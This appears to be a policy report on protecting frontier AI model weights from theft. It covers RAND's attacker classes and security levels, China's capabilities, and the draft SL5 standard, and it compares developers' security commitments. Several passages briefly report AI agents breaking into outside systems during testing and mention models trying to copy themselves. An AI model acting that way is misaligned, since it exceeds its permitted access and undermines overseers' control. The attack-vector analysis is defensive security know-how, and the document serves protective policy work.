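The number of feasible attack vectors grows most between OC2 and OC3. Amateurs score above 1 on ten vectors, OC2 attackers on 15, OC3 on 29, OC4 on 37 and OC5 on all 38. The state classes, OC4 and OC5, stand out more for how reliably their attacks work. OC3 attackers score 5 on only two vectors, OC4 attackers on nine and OC5 attackers on 20.

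The scores are for an average technology company with only SL1 protection, unless the vector is about overcoming a specific defence such as an air gap. They are not the odds that a particular frontier developer would lose its weights. Each score also covers only a single operation. If five independent operations each had a 30% chance of success, at least one would succeed 83% of the time.

RAND is also inconsistent about whose ability the scores measure. The note under the table refers to an arbitrary member of the class, but the accompanying explanation refers to the member best at that attack. This makes a large difference for OC3, because an insider might find it easy to copy a file that a gang overseas could not reach.

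### Five levels of protection

A system meets a security level if it can probably stop the attacker class of the same number. RAND first used the scores to set the measures for each level, requiring a measure against a given attack from the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on that attack. For instance, placing an agent in a job scores 1 for OC3 and 3 for OC4, so by this rule measures aimed specifically at planted employees first become necessary at SL4. RAND then adjusted the lists in further rounds with the experts.

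| Level | Main measures added to those of the level below |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Multifactor login, access limited to what each job requires, access logs, regular software updates, basic training |
| SL2 | Weights kept only on servers, encryption keys in a dedicated system, physical security keys for logging in, monitoring of every copy of the weights, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Weights on dedicated devices, an interface that makes copying hard, approval by more than one person for sensitive actions, an insider threat programme, mock attacks by elite outside teams, two independent layers of security |
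| SL4 | Isolated weight storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, confidential computing (which protects data while chips are using it), integrity tests for staff, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
| SL5 | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for the most sensitive US government secrets, supervision of everyone who enters, suppliers that are in-house or extremely reliable, eight independent layers |

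SL1 and SL2 are mostly ordinary good practice, applied without gaps. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 covers them mainly by letting fewer people access the weights and limiting everyone else to a query-only interface. RAND says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations. It considered SL5 unachievable in 2024 and expected developers to need help from national security agencies. A draft SL5 standard now proposes the details.

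#### Why one weak vector can undo a level

Many attack vectors are separate routes to the same file, so strong security on one doesn't make up for weak security on another. A company may guard its main copy of the weights very well and still have them stolen because a researcher left a second copy on a forgotten server.

An attacker's overall chance of success can depend mostly on the weakest route. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has ten independent routes, nine with a 1% chance of success and one with a 60% chance. If it tries them all, it succeeds about 63% of the time. Halving the risk on the nine well-defended routes lowers this only to 62%, while reducing the risk on the weak route to 1% lowers it to just under 10%. An inspector who finds nine excellent controls and one bad one should therefore judge the system mainly by the bad one.

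An attacker has to get through every layer of defence on its route. If it has a 30% chance at each layer, it gets through two independent layers 9% of the time and four less than 1% of the time. But an attacker with a large stock of zero-days might have a 90% chance at each layer, and would then get through two layers 81% of the time, four layers 66% and eight layers 43%. Adding more software of the same kind is therefore a weak defence against such an attacker.

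#### The step from SL3 to SL4

That difference is the main reason the step from SL3 to SL4 is so large. An SL3 system has to withstand an employee acting alone, or criminals who may know of a few flaws that defenders don't. At SL4 the attacker may know of dozens, and can also give an employee tools, money and a plan. RAND therefore calls for protections built into specialised hardware at the most critical points, instead of trusting software and general-purpose hardware. Developers may have to change how they set up their data centres to do this.

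Eight vectors that score 1 for OC3 become feasible at OC4: planting an employee, putting pressure on the organisation itself, getting past electronic locks, breaking into protected hardware, armed break-ins, picking up signals from equipment, hidden backdoors in security products, and model extraction. Most of these attacks need people, premises or influence over a supplier, which is why SL4 includes checks on investors and bans on devices near the weights. These measures would look excessive if criminals were the only concern. Only one vector, military takeover, first becomes feasible at OC5, so SL5 is mainly a response to attackers who are better at what an OC4 attacker can already do.

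SL3 gives some protection against a state because it removes the easy routes, forces the attacker to use scarcer tools and gives the defender more chances to notice an attack. But a developer that meets only SL3 has no good grounds for claiming that it can probably stop a determined intelligence service.

### Where China belongs on the scale

The scale ranks operations, not countries, so Chinese operations can fall into several classes. There is strong evidence that China can run OC4 operations against American targets, although most of what RAND cites is from 2024 or earlier.

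China has enough hackers to run many large operations at once. RAND cites 2023 testimony in which Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, implied that the country had more than 175,000 of them. If only a tenth were available, they could staff 175 operations of 100 people each. But Wray was asking Congress for money at the time, and the figure doesn't measure skill, so it is better evidence of how many hackers China has than of how good they are.

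China also has a legal advantage in collecting zero-days. According to RAND, Chinese law requires anyone who finds such a flaw to report it to the state before telling the company whose product is affected. The state reportedly uses these flaws in attacks. If so, it has the kind of steady supply that RAND, in its table, treats as typical of states. Chinese groups have also obtained flaws that the NSA had discovered and kept for its own use. They were using one, known as EpMe, at least four years before its public discovery.

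The best-documented operation on the list is the theft of records from the US Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency. A group based in China used a login stolen from a subcontractor to obtain tens of millions of background check records. Using a stolen login fits OC4, in which a capable state uses the easiest method that will work. Other claims are weaker. For example, RAND cites press reports that someone copied the contents of a US commerce secretary's laptop during a visit to China in 2007, but those reports describe a belief rather than a finding.

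The US intelligence agencies' 2023 threat assessment, as RAND summarises it, similarly found that several foreign agencies could penetrate and disrupt various kinds of critical American infrastructure. RAND infers that those industries' security resources don't reliably keep out foreign states. The September 2026 advisory is more recent, but it concerns distillation rather than break-ins by the Chinese state.

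#### Routine and top-priority operations

According to RAND, the leading states can each run more than 100 routine (OC4) operations a year, but only a handful of their operations are top-priority (OC5). At the maximum budgets, one top-priority operation costs about as much as 100 routine ones. A routine operation mostly reuses tools and access that the agency already has. In a top-priority operation, dedicated teams study a single organisation, develop methods for it and can wait years for an opening.

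Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's nuclear plant at Natanz that most observers attribute to the United States and Israel, is a good example of the second kind. RAND cites reports that the attackers used at least four zero-days, set up several front companies to get one mechanic into the plant and attacked five suppliers in preparation. None of the Chinese operations that RAND cites has publicly shown that combination. This is weak evidence that China can't do it, because many of the national security experts RAND spoke to said that most highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The EpMe case suggests that Chinese groups have at times had tools well ahead of what was publicly known. It is reasonable to assume that China can mount an OC5 operation, though the public record doesn't establish it.

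Cost suggests that a developer is more likely to face a routine operation than a top-priority one. A routine operation would cost $10 million or less, about 1% of the cost of a $1 billion training run, so a state that wanted the model would find theft attractive even with a modest chance of success. A top-priority operation could cost as much as training the model, so a state with enough chips might prefer to train its own. A state without enough chips would still have to want the model more than anything else those 1,000 specialists could steal.

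This makes OC4 the minimum attacker to defend against for any model that would be expensive for China to reproduce. Defending against OC5 makes sense for a model that a government would rank among its few most important intelligence targets. A model that can automate AI research or find serious flaws in other countries' software might well qualify. A standard could therefore start at SL4 and require SL5 when a model reaches a specified capability, provided that work on SL5 starts early enough for it to be ready by then.

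Which attackers a developer should defend against also depends on where it keeps its machines. RAND assumes a foreign state working in secret. Weights are much harder to protect in a country whose own intelligence services use state power against organisations at home. An American company that puts its weights in a data centre abroad has to consider the host government as well as China.

### How far to trust the scale

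The experts broadly agreed about the weaker attackers and the lower levels, but disagreed more about stronger attackers. They largely agreed about digital intrusion, while their answers varied widely on physical access, suppliers, human intelligence and unusual access to networks, the areas where states have the biggest advantage over criminals.

They disagreed most about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the measures listed for SL3 were enough to keep out every attacker, including the most capable states, which would make the heavy costs of SL4 and SL5 unnecessary. Others claimed that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation, in which case a developer could pay for SL5 and still lose its weights.

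RAND doesn't resolve the dispute, and public evidence can't settle it. The record of breaches counts against the first group, since attackers have got into American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft, all of which invest heavily in security. But those organisations have huge networks with many things to steal, whereas a developer can concentrate on protecting one large file. That gives some reason to hope the second group is too pessimistic.

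The measures that reduce productivity most were also the most disputed. Some experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless a company cuts the number of people authorised to access them to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. They disagreed just as strongly about limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which some considered an extremely useful defence that would do little harm to legitimate users and others considered ineffective and harmful. They agreed that confidential computing would be a major improvement, though in 2024 it wasn't ready for production use.

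RAND treats an attack with a score of 1 as probably infeasible, but that score covers any chance of success up to 20%. An ordinary company might accept a one-in-six risk from an exotic attack, but that risk is high for a file whose theft can't be reversed. RAND's count of attack vectors is also inconsistent, since the text refers to eight that only OC4 or OC5 attackers can use, while the table shows nine.

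The scores may also be too low. States probably have techniques that none of the experts had heard of. A study that RAND cites found that a zero-day typically stays secret for five years after an exploit developer finds it, so the attacks visible today reflect what states could do some time ago. The price of building an attack from scratch also overstates the cost to a state that can reuse tools it built for other targets.

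Some scores already look out of date. Distillation scores 2 for OC3 and OC4 and 3 for OC5, which seems low given the industrial-scale campaigns that US agencies described in 2026. The scores may have been right about near-perfect copies, but an official who read them in 2024 would have underestimated the problem. RAND had marked distillation as an attack that could change very quickly, along with social engineering, password guessing and the other AI-specific vectors.

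### What AI does to the cost of an attack

The five classes are based partly on attackers' staff, time and money, and AI reduces how much of each an attack requires. In 2024 RAND noted that language models were already automating deceptive messages aimed at particular employees. In a later RAND study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) compared AI agents with humans in offensive cyber operations more broadly. An agent here is a model that can use software tools and carry out a long task with little supervision.

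As the title indicates, the main change is at the bottom of the scale. A person with few skills and a good agent may be able to run an operation that used to take a professional, which would move some attackers from OC1 to OC2 or higher. Sperisen and colleagues also argue that agents are now too capable for the simpler settings researchers have used to test them, and that tests probably need to include defenders who can detect and respond to attacks. Such tests cost more, and their results depend on how good the defenders are. Success against an unmonitored system doesn't show that an agent could steal from a frontier developer, whose security staff watch for attacks. But the incidents in which developers' own agents got into outside systems during testing show that these abilities can work outside the laboratory.

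Further up the scale, AI helps attackers match a state's labour more than its other resources. A criminal group of ten working for six months puts in 60 person-months, while a routine state operation with 100 people working for a year puts in 1,200. To match that, the group would need agents that multiplied each member's output twentyfold. Agents working in parallel might eventually do that for searching code and writing attacks, but they wouldn't give the group legal cover, a tap on a telephone network or an employee planted years earlier. Most of the eight vectors that first become feasible at OC4 depend on such things, so AI is more likely to give criminals a state's hacking skill than the full range of its capabilities.

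The definitions have not changed to reflect this. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' 2026 report, which extends the scale to algorithmic insights, reproduces the five classes with the same staff numbers and budgets as in 2024. The definitions still work if they are read as describing what an operation can achieve, because they cover operations "comparable to" the work of a given number of people. Three criminals whose agents do the hacking of 100 professionals would then count as close to OC4 for digital attacks. But the feasibility scores are estimates of what each class could do in 2024, and the lists of measures depend on those scores. A developer that implemented every measure on the SL3 list might no longer stop the criminals the list was designed to stop.

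Defenders can use the same agents to find flaws in their own systems first. RAND already expected an SL4 security team to be able to discover zero-days itself, which in 2024 meant hiring rare specialists. Easier discovery helps whichever side acts sooner. When a defender finds a flaw in someone else's software, it still has to wait for a fix, while an attacker can use the flaw the same day.

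## What top-level security requires, and how much it slows research

RAND's 2024 lists name the measures an SL5 system needs, but they don't describe how a developer would train models or do research under them. Without that detail, nobody can judge whether a developer would lose a little of its speed under SL5 or most of it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) supplies much of what is missing. The draft (version 0.1, March 2026) was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group with about 100 technical members, including security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data centre operators. Its acknowledgements include senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI who contributed, which doesn't mean that either company endorses the text.

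The draft assumes an OC5 attacker (1,000 experts, years of work, up to $1 billion). It is mainly for a developer that is close to automating AI research, and so gains more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. That may be too late. Developers on the default path will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5, according to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the Institute for Security and Technology, which hosted the group.

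The draft contains about 40 controls, written as additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's standard catalogue of security controls. It covers only measures that take years to prepare. A developer would also need most of the controls in existing high-security baselines, so the burden described below is a minimum.

### The air gap

The developer would train, study and use its protected models on an "SL5 Network" with no connection to any outside network. Researchers working on it couldn't look things up online, install a public software package or use another company's model. Everything from outside, including training data, code and prompts, would wait in a separate staging area until it passed automated screening.

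Screening could cause serious delays. In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues require a person to review at least a sample of the material that the software flags. If, for example, a training set had 15 trillion tokens and the software flagged one in 10,000, there would be 1.5 billion tokens to review. Reading them all at 20,000 tokens an hour would take one person 75,000 hours, or roughly 40 working years. Reviewing a sample is quicker but misses more. Thiergart and colleagues also acknowledge that no existing detector holds up against sophisticated attackers.

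The air gap would also stop the developer from selling access to a protected model over the internet. In *Security*, a talk she gave as co-leader of the Task Force, Thiergart (2025) listed as an open question whether a developer could keep running a model for users at all under SL5. For a company that depends on customers' fees, losing those sales would probably be the largest cost. It could still sell access to older or weaker models from ordinary data centres, but its competitors might be selling access to their best models.

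Some of the design is meant to limit the disruption. The network can extend to several buildings, including an office in San Francisco, so researchers don't have to live next to a remote data centre, which Thiergart said none of them want to do. Each link between buildings passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. Every office on the network has to meet the same physical security rules as the data centre.

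### The weight enclave

Within the SL5 Network, weight enclaves isolate the machines that directly access the protected weights. Developers train models and do interpretability research, the study of a model's internal workings, inside these enclaves. The machines run only code that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody may write and run code on them interactively.

Requiring approval for each attempt would be a large change to how people do research. Someone studying a model usually tries something, looks at the result and changes a line or two before trying again. If each approval took a day, a researcher who now makes ten attempts in a day would need ten working days to make the same ten. Submitting several variants together would save time, but not when each attempt depends on the result of the last.

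Thiergart and colleagues respond by keeping as much work as possible outside the enclaves. Less sensitive models can run elsewhere on the SL5 Network, where staff can try out new code more freely. A protected model can write and run its own experiments in confined environments outside the enclave, without full human review. Staff can also question a protected model through an interface, which is enough for much of the behavioral testing.

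### How fast data can leave

The last line of defence for the weights is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. It slows even a thief whom nobody has noticed, because the connection speed sets a minimum time for copying a file. Copying out a 2-terabyte model takes about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, but about 185 days at 1 megabit a second.

The draft sets no specific limit. Each developer would choose one to suit the size of its model and the attacker it expects, and the draft lists the right thresholds as an open question. The table below shows the trade-off. Its third column assumes that the thief first shrinks the copy to a quarter of its size by storing each weight less precisely, which often reduces a model's ability only slightly. The last column shows how much text could leave legitimately, at four bytes per token.

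| Limit | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Time to copy 0.5 terabytes | Text that can leave each second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes | 312 million tokens |
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours | 11 hours | 3.1 million tokens |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 46 days | 31,000 tokens |
| 100 kilobits a second | 5 years | 15 months | 3,100 tokens |

An OC5 attacker could wait out the 185 days. But legitimate traffic uses the same connection, and if the attacker can use only a tenth of its capacity without being noticed, the theft takes ten times as long. Extra copies of the model shorten the theft. If a developer keeps the same weights in five enclaves, an attacker inside all five could take a different fifth of the file from each, which would cut 185 days to 37. A useful limit therefore has to apply to all copies of a model together.

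How much the limit slows research depends on what has to leave the enclave. Text is compact enough that, at 1 megabit a second, more than 600 copies of a model could each send out 50 tokens a second. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning first to make room for more. Interpretability data is far larger. In an illustrative model with 100 layers and 10,000 two-byte values per layer, the internal state for a single token fills 2 megabytes and takes 16 seconds to send out. The data for a 1,000-token passage takes almost four and a half hours. Researchers would have to analyse such data inside the enclave, where every change to their code needs approval.

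The limit does almost nothing to protect algorithmic insights, because they take up so little data. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), part of a fictional scenario about AI progress, compares stealing 1 kilobyte of key insights a month with stealing 2 terabytes of weights. It puts the difference at a factor of about a million, but its figures give a factor of two billion. At 1 megabit a second, a kilobyte would take less than a hundredth of a second to send.

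#### Training at several sites

The limit could also prevent a developer from training one model at several sites. Each enclave must be in a single facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange the adjustments they calculate, and a full set can be as large as the model. At 1 megabit a second, exchanging a set that large would take about six months.

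Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted physical media, such as disks. In one speculative method from the draft, each site would do reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and the sites would exchange their adjustments to the model by disk once a day. This suits reinforcement learning better than pre-training because much of the computing goes into the model's attempts, which the sites can run separately. If no such method works, the developer would have to fit its largest training runs within the power and chips available at one site. Thiergart and colleagues ask for evidence that a long-distance network link could withstand a state attacker, which might let them relax the rule.

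### Buildings and chips

Every computer on the SL5 Network, and every desk where someone uses the network, must be in what the draft calls a Red Zone. This is a sealed area whose rules are adapted from those for rooms where US intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive secrets. It has no windows unless safety codes require them. Nobody may bring in a wireless device or make a video call, and everyone enters through a pair of interlocking doors. Shielding blocks electromagnetic signals that a spy could use to reconstruct data. The racks inside a weight enclave also need their own shielding, which must reduce signal power by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion.

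These rules would end working from home on protected projects and make it harder to consult a colleague in another city. Repairs would take longer because an outside technician would need an escort. Some of the rules may be unnecessary if the developer wants to protect only weights and encryption keys. Soundproofing, for example, does little to protect a file of several terabytes, but it can keep someone from overhearing a research insight.

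The chips need their own protection because the weights have to be unencrypted while a chip calculates with them. In the draft's design, an AI accelerator (a chip specialised for training and running models) receives encrypted data, decrypts it internally and encrypts the results before the rest of the computer can read them. It also rejects unsigned code, proves to other machines which software it is running, and encrypts its links to other accelerators. Even an intruder who has taken over the rest of the computer then can't read the weights.

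Current chips fall short of this. Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators rely on a secure area in the computer's main processor to isolate their memory, and that commercial designs don't account for physical attacks. Current chips also can't stop an intruder from combining individually permitted operations to leak data. The draft describes two possible remedies. The chip could check that operations run in an approved order, or the developer could allow only larger blocks of code that it has already verified. Either would slow the engineers who write low-level code to speed up training, because each new routine would need checking. Thiergart and colleagues don't estimate how much these protections would slow computation.

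### Vetting and escorts

The draft sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances, and the company repeats its checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. From the third level up, staff must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. From the fourth level up, they must also give notice of travel, and at the fifth they must accept restrictions that continue after they leave. Two people must approve any critical operation on the weights, and at least one of them must be at the fifth level.

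The rule on who can enter a Red Zone may slow research the most. Only people at the fifth level may enter without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. The fifth level is for people who directly handle the weights, but every researcher on the network has to work in a Red Zone. Read literally, the draft requires a developer either to vet all its researchers to the highest level or to pay fifth-level staff to watch the rest. If one escort could watch ten people, 500 researchers would need 50 escorts on every shift. This may be unintended, and a later version could set a lower level for offices that hold no weights.

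Many of the developers' technical staff aren't US citizens, and Thiergart considers some of them irreplaceable. She also thinks government clearances are too slow for the industry. The draft therefore relies on private checks, but it leaves open what would count as equivalent screening for foreigners and how much of the monitoring would be feasible under privacy laws in California and Illinois.

### Suppliers

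A developer at SL5 would also have to check what it buys. It would keep an inventory of suppliers ranked by importance, pass its requirements down to subcontractors, test a sample of accelerators before accepting them, and inspect critical parts with methods such as X-rays. If it couldn't trust a component, it might have to commission or build its own. These checks would delay the use of new hardware. When each generation of chips is much faster than the last, a delay of a few months significantly reduces the computing power a developer has.

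Software may be harder to check because there is so much of it. Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, writes in the policy proposal *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that leading developers can have billions of lines of code. That figure comes from a source about Google, so a younger company probably has much less. But researchers everywhere depend on free tools, some of them maintained by one person in their spare time. Rewriting these tools in-house reduces the risk that an outsider has planted something in them. But few people have used the new code, so fewer of its flaws have been found, and the work requires engineers who could themselves be insider threats.

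### How large the slowdown might be

Nobody has measured how much SL5 would slow research. No developer is known to work at that level, and neither the draft nor its critics compare similar teams with and without these controls. Estimates therefore rest on judgements about how researchers work.

A simple calculation shows what the disagreement is about. Let f be the share of research that needs direct access to the protected weights, and suppose this work takes k times as long under SL5 while everything else continues at its old pace. The total time is then

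(1 − f) + f × k

times what it was before. If k is 3 and f is 20%, research takes 1.4 times as long. If f is 80%, it takes 2.6 times as long. The air gap would probably slow the remaining work too. If that work took 20% longer, the lower figure would rise from 1.4 to 1.56.

People who expect a large slowdown think f and k are both high. Researchers would wait for approval before running an experiment or using a new tool, which would lengthen the time from idea to result. They couldn't freely export data or use the newest model as an assistant, and this loss would grow from small to large as models improved to match human researchers. They would also see fewer of other teams' results. Staff who joined a company because it moved fast might enjoy their work less, and some might leave.

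Compartmentalisation, which means letting people know only what their own task requires, could cause an especially large slowdown. Thiergart said that the extreme form typical of government programmes would bring "prohibitive productivity costs". She leads an effort to promote SL5, so she has no obvious reason to exaggerate them, but this was her own assessment after talking to developers, and she offered no data. Splitting 200 researchers into four groups of 50 that can't talk to each other reduces the possible pairs of collaborators from 19,900 to 4,900. Most of the lost pairs would never have worked together, but nobody can tell in advance which ones would have mattered.

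Safety research could suffer more than research on new capabilities. Much safety work involves experiments on the most capable model available, because dangerous behaviour may not appear in weaker ones, whereas capabilities researchers can use small models outside the enclave to test many ideas for improving training. Interpretability research needs both the weights and large amounts of data, so both the signed-code rule and the limit on outgoing data would constrain it. Outside testers would have to come to a Red Zone and work under escort. But safety researchers who only need to question the model could continue much as before, provided they worked on the SL5 Network.

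The Task Force argues that good design can keep f low and stop k from growing too much. The draft's separation between the enclaves and the wider network is a serious attempt at this. The separation also partly answers the worry about using the newest model, since a protected model can design and run experiments within the SL5 Network. If AI does most of the research, restrictions on people matter less. Dean predicted that automation would let the leading American company cut the number of employees with access to its latest insights from about 2,000 to 200, then to about 100. His scenario assumed very fast automation, so it isn't evidence that a developer could work with so few people today.

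The draft as written would probably cause a large slowdown in interpretability and other work on the weights. For other research, the slowdown depends on how good the tools are, and especially on how quickly the developer can test and sign code. Trials could replace some of this guesswork. MATS, a research training programme, reports in its biography of Thiergart that her team is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers. Giving two similar teams the same research task, one inside a mock data centre and one outside, would provide a first estimate of k.

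### The pauses of 2026

Developers have already stopped some work to tighten their controls, mostly after their AI agents got into outside systems. Reuters reported in August 2026, in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, that OpenAI had paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened requirements. For two weeks, the company also paused reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. It began releasing Astra on 3 September. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and reassigned about 150 engineers, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

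OpenAI's experience is mildly encouraging, because it stopped some of its most important work and still released a leading model within a month. But these pauses ended once the companies had better controls, whereas SL5 would slow daily work for as long as it was in force. Those controls were also mainly for containing AI agents, and don't include most of what the draft requires against spies. If the 150 engineers who were moved stayed for six months, that would be 75 years of labour, though what the company lost depends on what they would otherwise have done.

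The pauses do support the Task Force's argument for preparing early. A company has less reason to stop work to build strong controls if it already has them when a model turns out to be dangerous.

### What has to start years ahead

A company can introduce two-person approval or ban phones from a room fairly quickly, but other measures take longer. The manufacturer has to include security features in a chip before sending the design to the factory, so a developer must negotiate for them while the chip is still in planning. If that process took three years, a developer that began when the draft appeared in March 2026 would get its chips in 2029, at the end of the Task Force's target period. Electromagnetic shielding should be installed during a building's construction where possible, and a vetting department needs time to hire investigators and vet a large staff.

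SL3 is much quicker to reach than SL5. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls designed to be introduced gradually over six to 12 months. SL5 takes longer mainly because of the buildings, chips and vetting it requires.

The Task Force's six-month period for switching on SL5 therefore begins only after years of preparation, when a developer already has the building, the accelerators and most of the vetted staff. Dean estimated that going from SL3 to SL5 for weights would take about 12 months even if a government made it a top priority. He also reports an anonymous poll at security workshops in which respondents tended to expect it to take more than six months. These estimates are for an emergency effort without the Task Force's preparation, so they don't contradict its goal, but they do suggest that a developer that waits until the danger is clear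 will be too late.

Nevo argues that preparing to switch on SL5 doesn't in itself slow AI progress, because nobody has to work under the controls until they are needed. This is largely right about researchers' daily work, and it makes early preparation easier to justify than immediate SL5. But preparation uses money and security engineers that a company could use elsewhere, and chip designers who work on tamper protection can't spend that time making chips faster. The controls would also start slowing work when a model became able to do AI research, which is when a developer would least want to lose time.

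### What only a government can supply

Thiergart and colleagues consider SL5 the first level that requires industry and government to work together. Vetting is the clearest case, because a company can interview an applicant's references and search lawful private sources but can't check what intelligence agencies know about that person. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that developers may need classified contracts, an arrangement for sharing information or new legal powers. Nevo adds that stricter screening may require exceptions to employment law, for which US nuclear regulation offers a precedent.

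Some equipment is also unavailable to private companies. They can't ordinarily buy the encryption devices that the NSA certifies for classified information, so the draft allows a weaker commercial grade. It is unclear whether that grade is enough against an OC5 attacker. The government has also withheld some anti-tamper technology because it is sensitive. Nevo wants agencies to license or release what they can, and to fund chips that resist physical attack.

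Developers can hire testers, but a commercial team can't reproduce everything a state would do. Nevo proposes quarterly exercises in which the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems with real zero-days, physical intrusion and insiders' credentials. Buildings also lack independent approval. Under the draft, a company's own security chief certifies that its Red Zones meet the rules, and the authors question how much assurance this gives.

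The most expensive item on Nevo's list is a data centre built to SL5, which would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own it and run it together with companies, much as it does with the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Small pilot sites, which could run models but not pre-train them, would come first. They could also take in a model whose dangers were discovered only after training. Large technology companies already finance data centres on this scale, so cost alone doesn't require government ownership. The better reasons for it are access to classified technology and counterintelligence, and the chance for several developers to share a facility that none of them would build alone.

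*AI Security Priorities* recommends many of the same measures. Its experts ranked confidential computing fourth among the ten most important priorities, partnerships between government and industry sixth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Their top priority was a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI, which no company could carry out.

So far the government has offered mainly advice. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists among them strict limits on which network connections are permitted, limits on copying weights, and a rule that a run may start or resume only if the company's leaders are satisfied with the risk assessment. These practices would help against a model that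 tries to copy itself, and some would also hinder a thief. But they allow monitored connections to outside networks, which SL5 forbids, and they don't give developers the vetting powers or classified equipment that, according to the draft, they may need.

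## Judging how secure the developers are now

Outsiders cannot easily tell how far the developers are from these levels, because a company that described its defences in full would help attackers. A regulator without the power to inspect therefore has to rely on companies' promises, their reports on their own models, independent ratings, staff testimony and records of past incidents. Most of this evidence concerns what companies intend to do, and very little of what is public comes from anyone who has tried to break in.

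### Which attackers each company says it can stop

Most leading developers publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous abilities the company will look for in its models and how it will respond. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies published one after a 2024 summit in Seoul. Six others, including Zhipu and MiniMax, had promised a framework but not published it, and Alibaba and DeepSeek had never promised one.

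A promise to protect the weights means little unless it specifies which attackers it covers. The table compares the five largest American developers on this point. The first three rows draw on a comparison by AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks AI companies' safety practices. That comparison was made before Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026. The other two rows draw on Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* and xAI's *Risk Management Framework*, both from 2025.

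| Developer | Attackers it says it will stop | Attackers it excludes or leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (ASL-3 standard) | Criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary insiders, and states using untargeted methods | States that specifically target Anthropic, about ten other groups with state-level resources, and sophisticated or state-compromised insiders |
| OpenAI ("High" standard) | Names none | Doesn't say |
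| Google DeepMind | Depends on the model: it recommends protection from about SL2 up to about SL4 | Top-priority state operations (OC5) |
| Meta | Names none | Doesn't say |
| xAI | A "motivated non-state actor" | States, by implication |

None of the five developers claims that it can already stop a state that specifically targets it. Google DeepMind's written plans come closest, but they call for SL4 only once AI research is done largely without humans, and for about SL3 for slightly less capable models. The company describes these levels as recommendations, and AI Lab Watch found no details that would make the plans credible.

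OpenAI's "High" standard covers sensible topics, but so vaguely that AI Lab Watch thought it would be hard to tell whether a company met it. AI Lab Watch guessed that the measures amounted to SL2 or slightly better. OpenAI had not yet defined its stricter "Critical" standard.

Meta promises to protect its most dangerous models against theft as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable". In the Gordon-Loeb model, a company that counted only its own losses would choose roughly this much protection, so the promise adds little to what Meta would do anyway.

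AI Lab Watch also points out that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all allowed themselves exceptions to their security commitments if a competitor used weaker protection. OpenAI's exception was the narrowest. It would lower its safeguards only after rigorously confirming what the competitor had done, would say so publicly, and would stay more protective than the competitor. Google DeepMind said that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. These exceptions are good evidence that the companies think they can invest in security only if their rivals do too, as Brundage's argument predicts.

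### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard and the insider exception

Anthropic has published more about its security than the other developers, which makes it the easiest to criticise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first issued in September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. When a model's abilities crossed a threshold, Anthropic had to bring in the next level's safeguards, some against misuse by customers and some against theft.

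Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company said it wasn't sure the model needed them, but it preferred to develop and test them before they became necessary.

In October 2024, Anthropic described the security measures it planned. Employees would get only temporary access to the model weights, and only after giving a reason, confirming the request with a physical security device and getting a colleague's approval. Work computers would run only approved software. The company would also plant fake weight files to catch intruders and sweep its offices for listening devices. Anthropic called the list non-binding but said that many of the measures were already in place. The listed measures resemble those RAND sets out for SL3.

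Under ASL-3, Anthropic promises to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Until 14 May 2025, the only attackers its policy excluded from "most" were highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. That day, eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic made what it called a minor revision, extending the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders, whether or not they worked for a state, and to any insider whom a state had compromised.

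AI Lab Watch disagreed, noting that the group excluded under the new wording includes people who can request access to systems that process the weights, and that there are probably many of them. The group's size matters even if everyone in it is honest, because an outsider can take over an honest employee's account. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of taking over each person's account. The attacker's chance of getting at least one account is 18% if 20 people can request access, and more than 99% if 500 can. The chance of theft is lower, because the attacker would still have to get past the second person's approval, but the example shows why an exception for insiders also weakens protection against outsiders.

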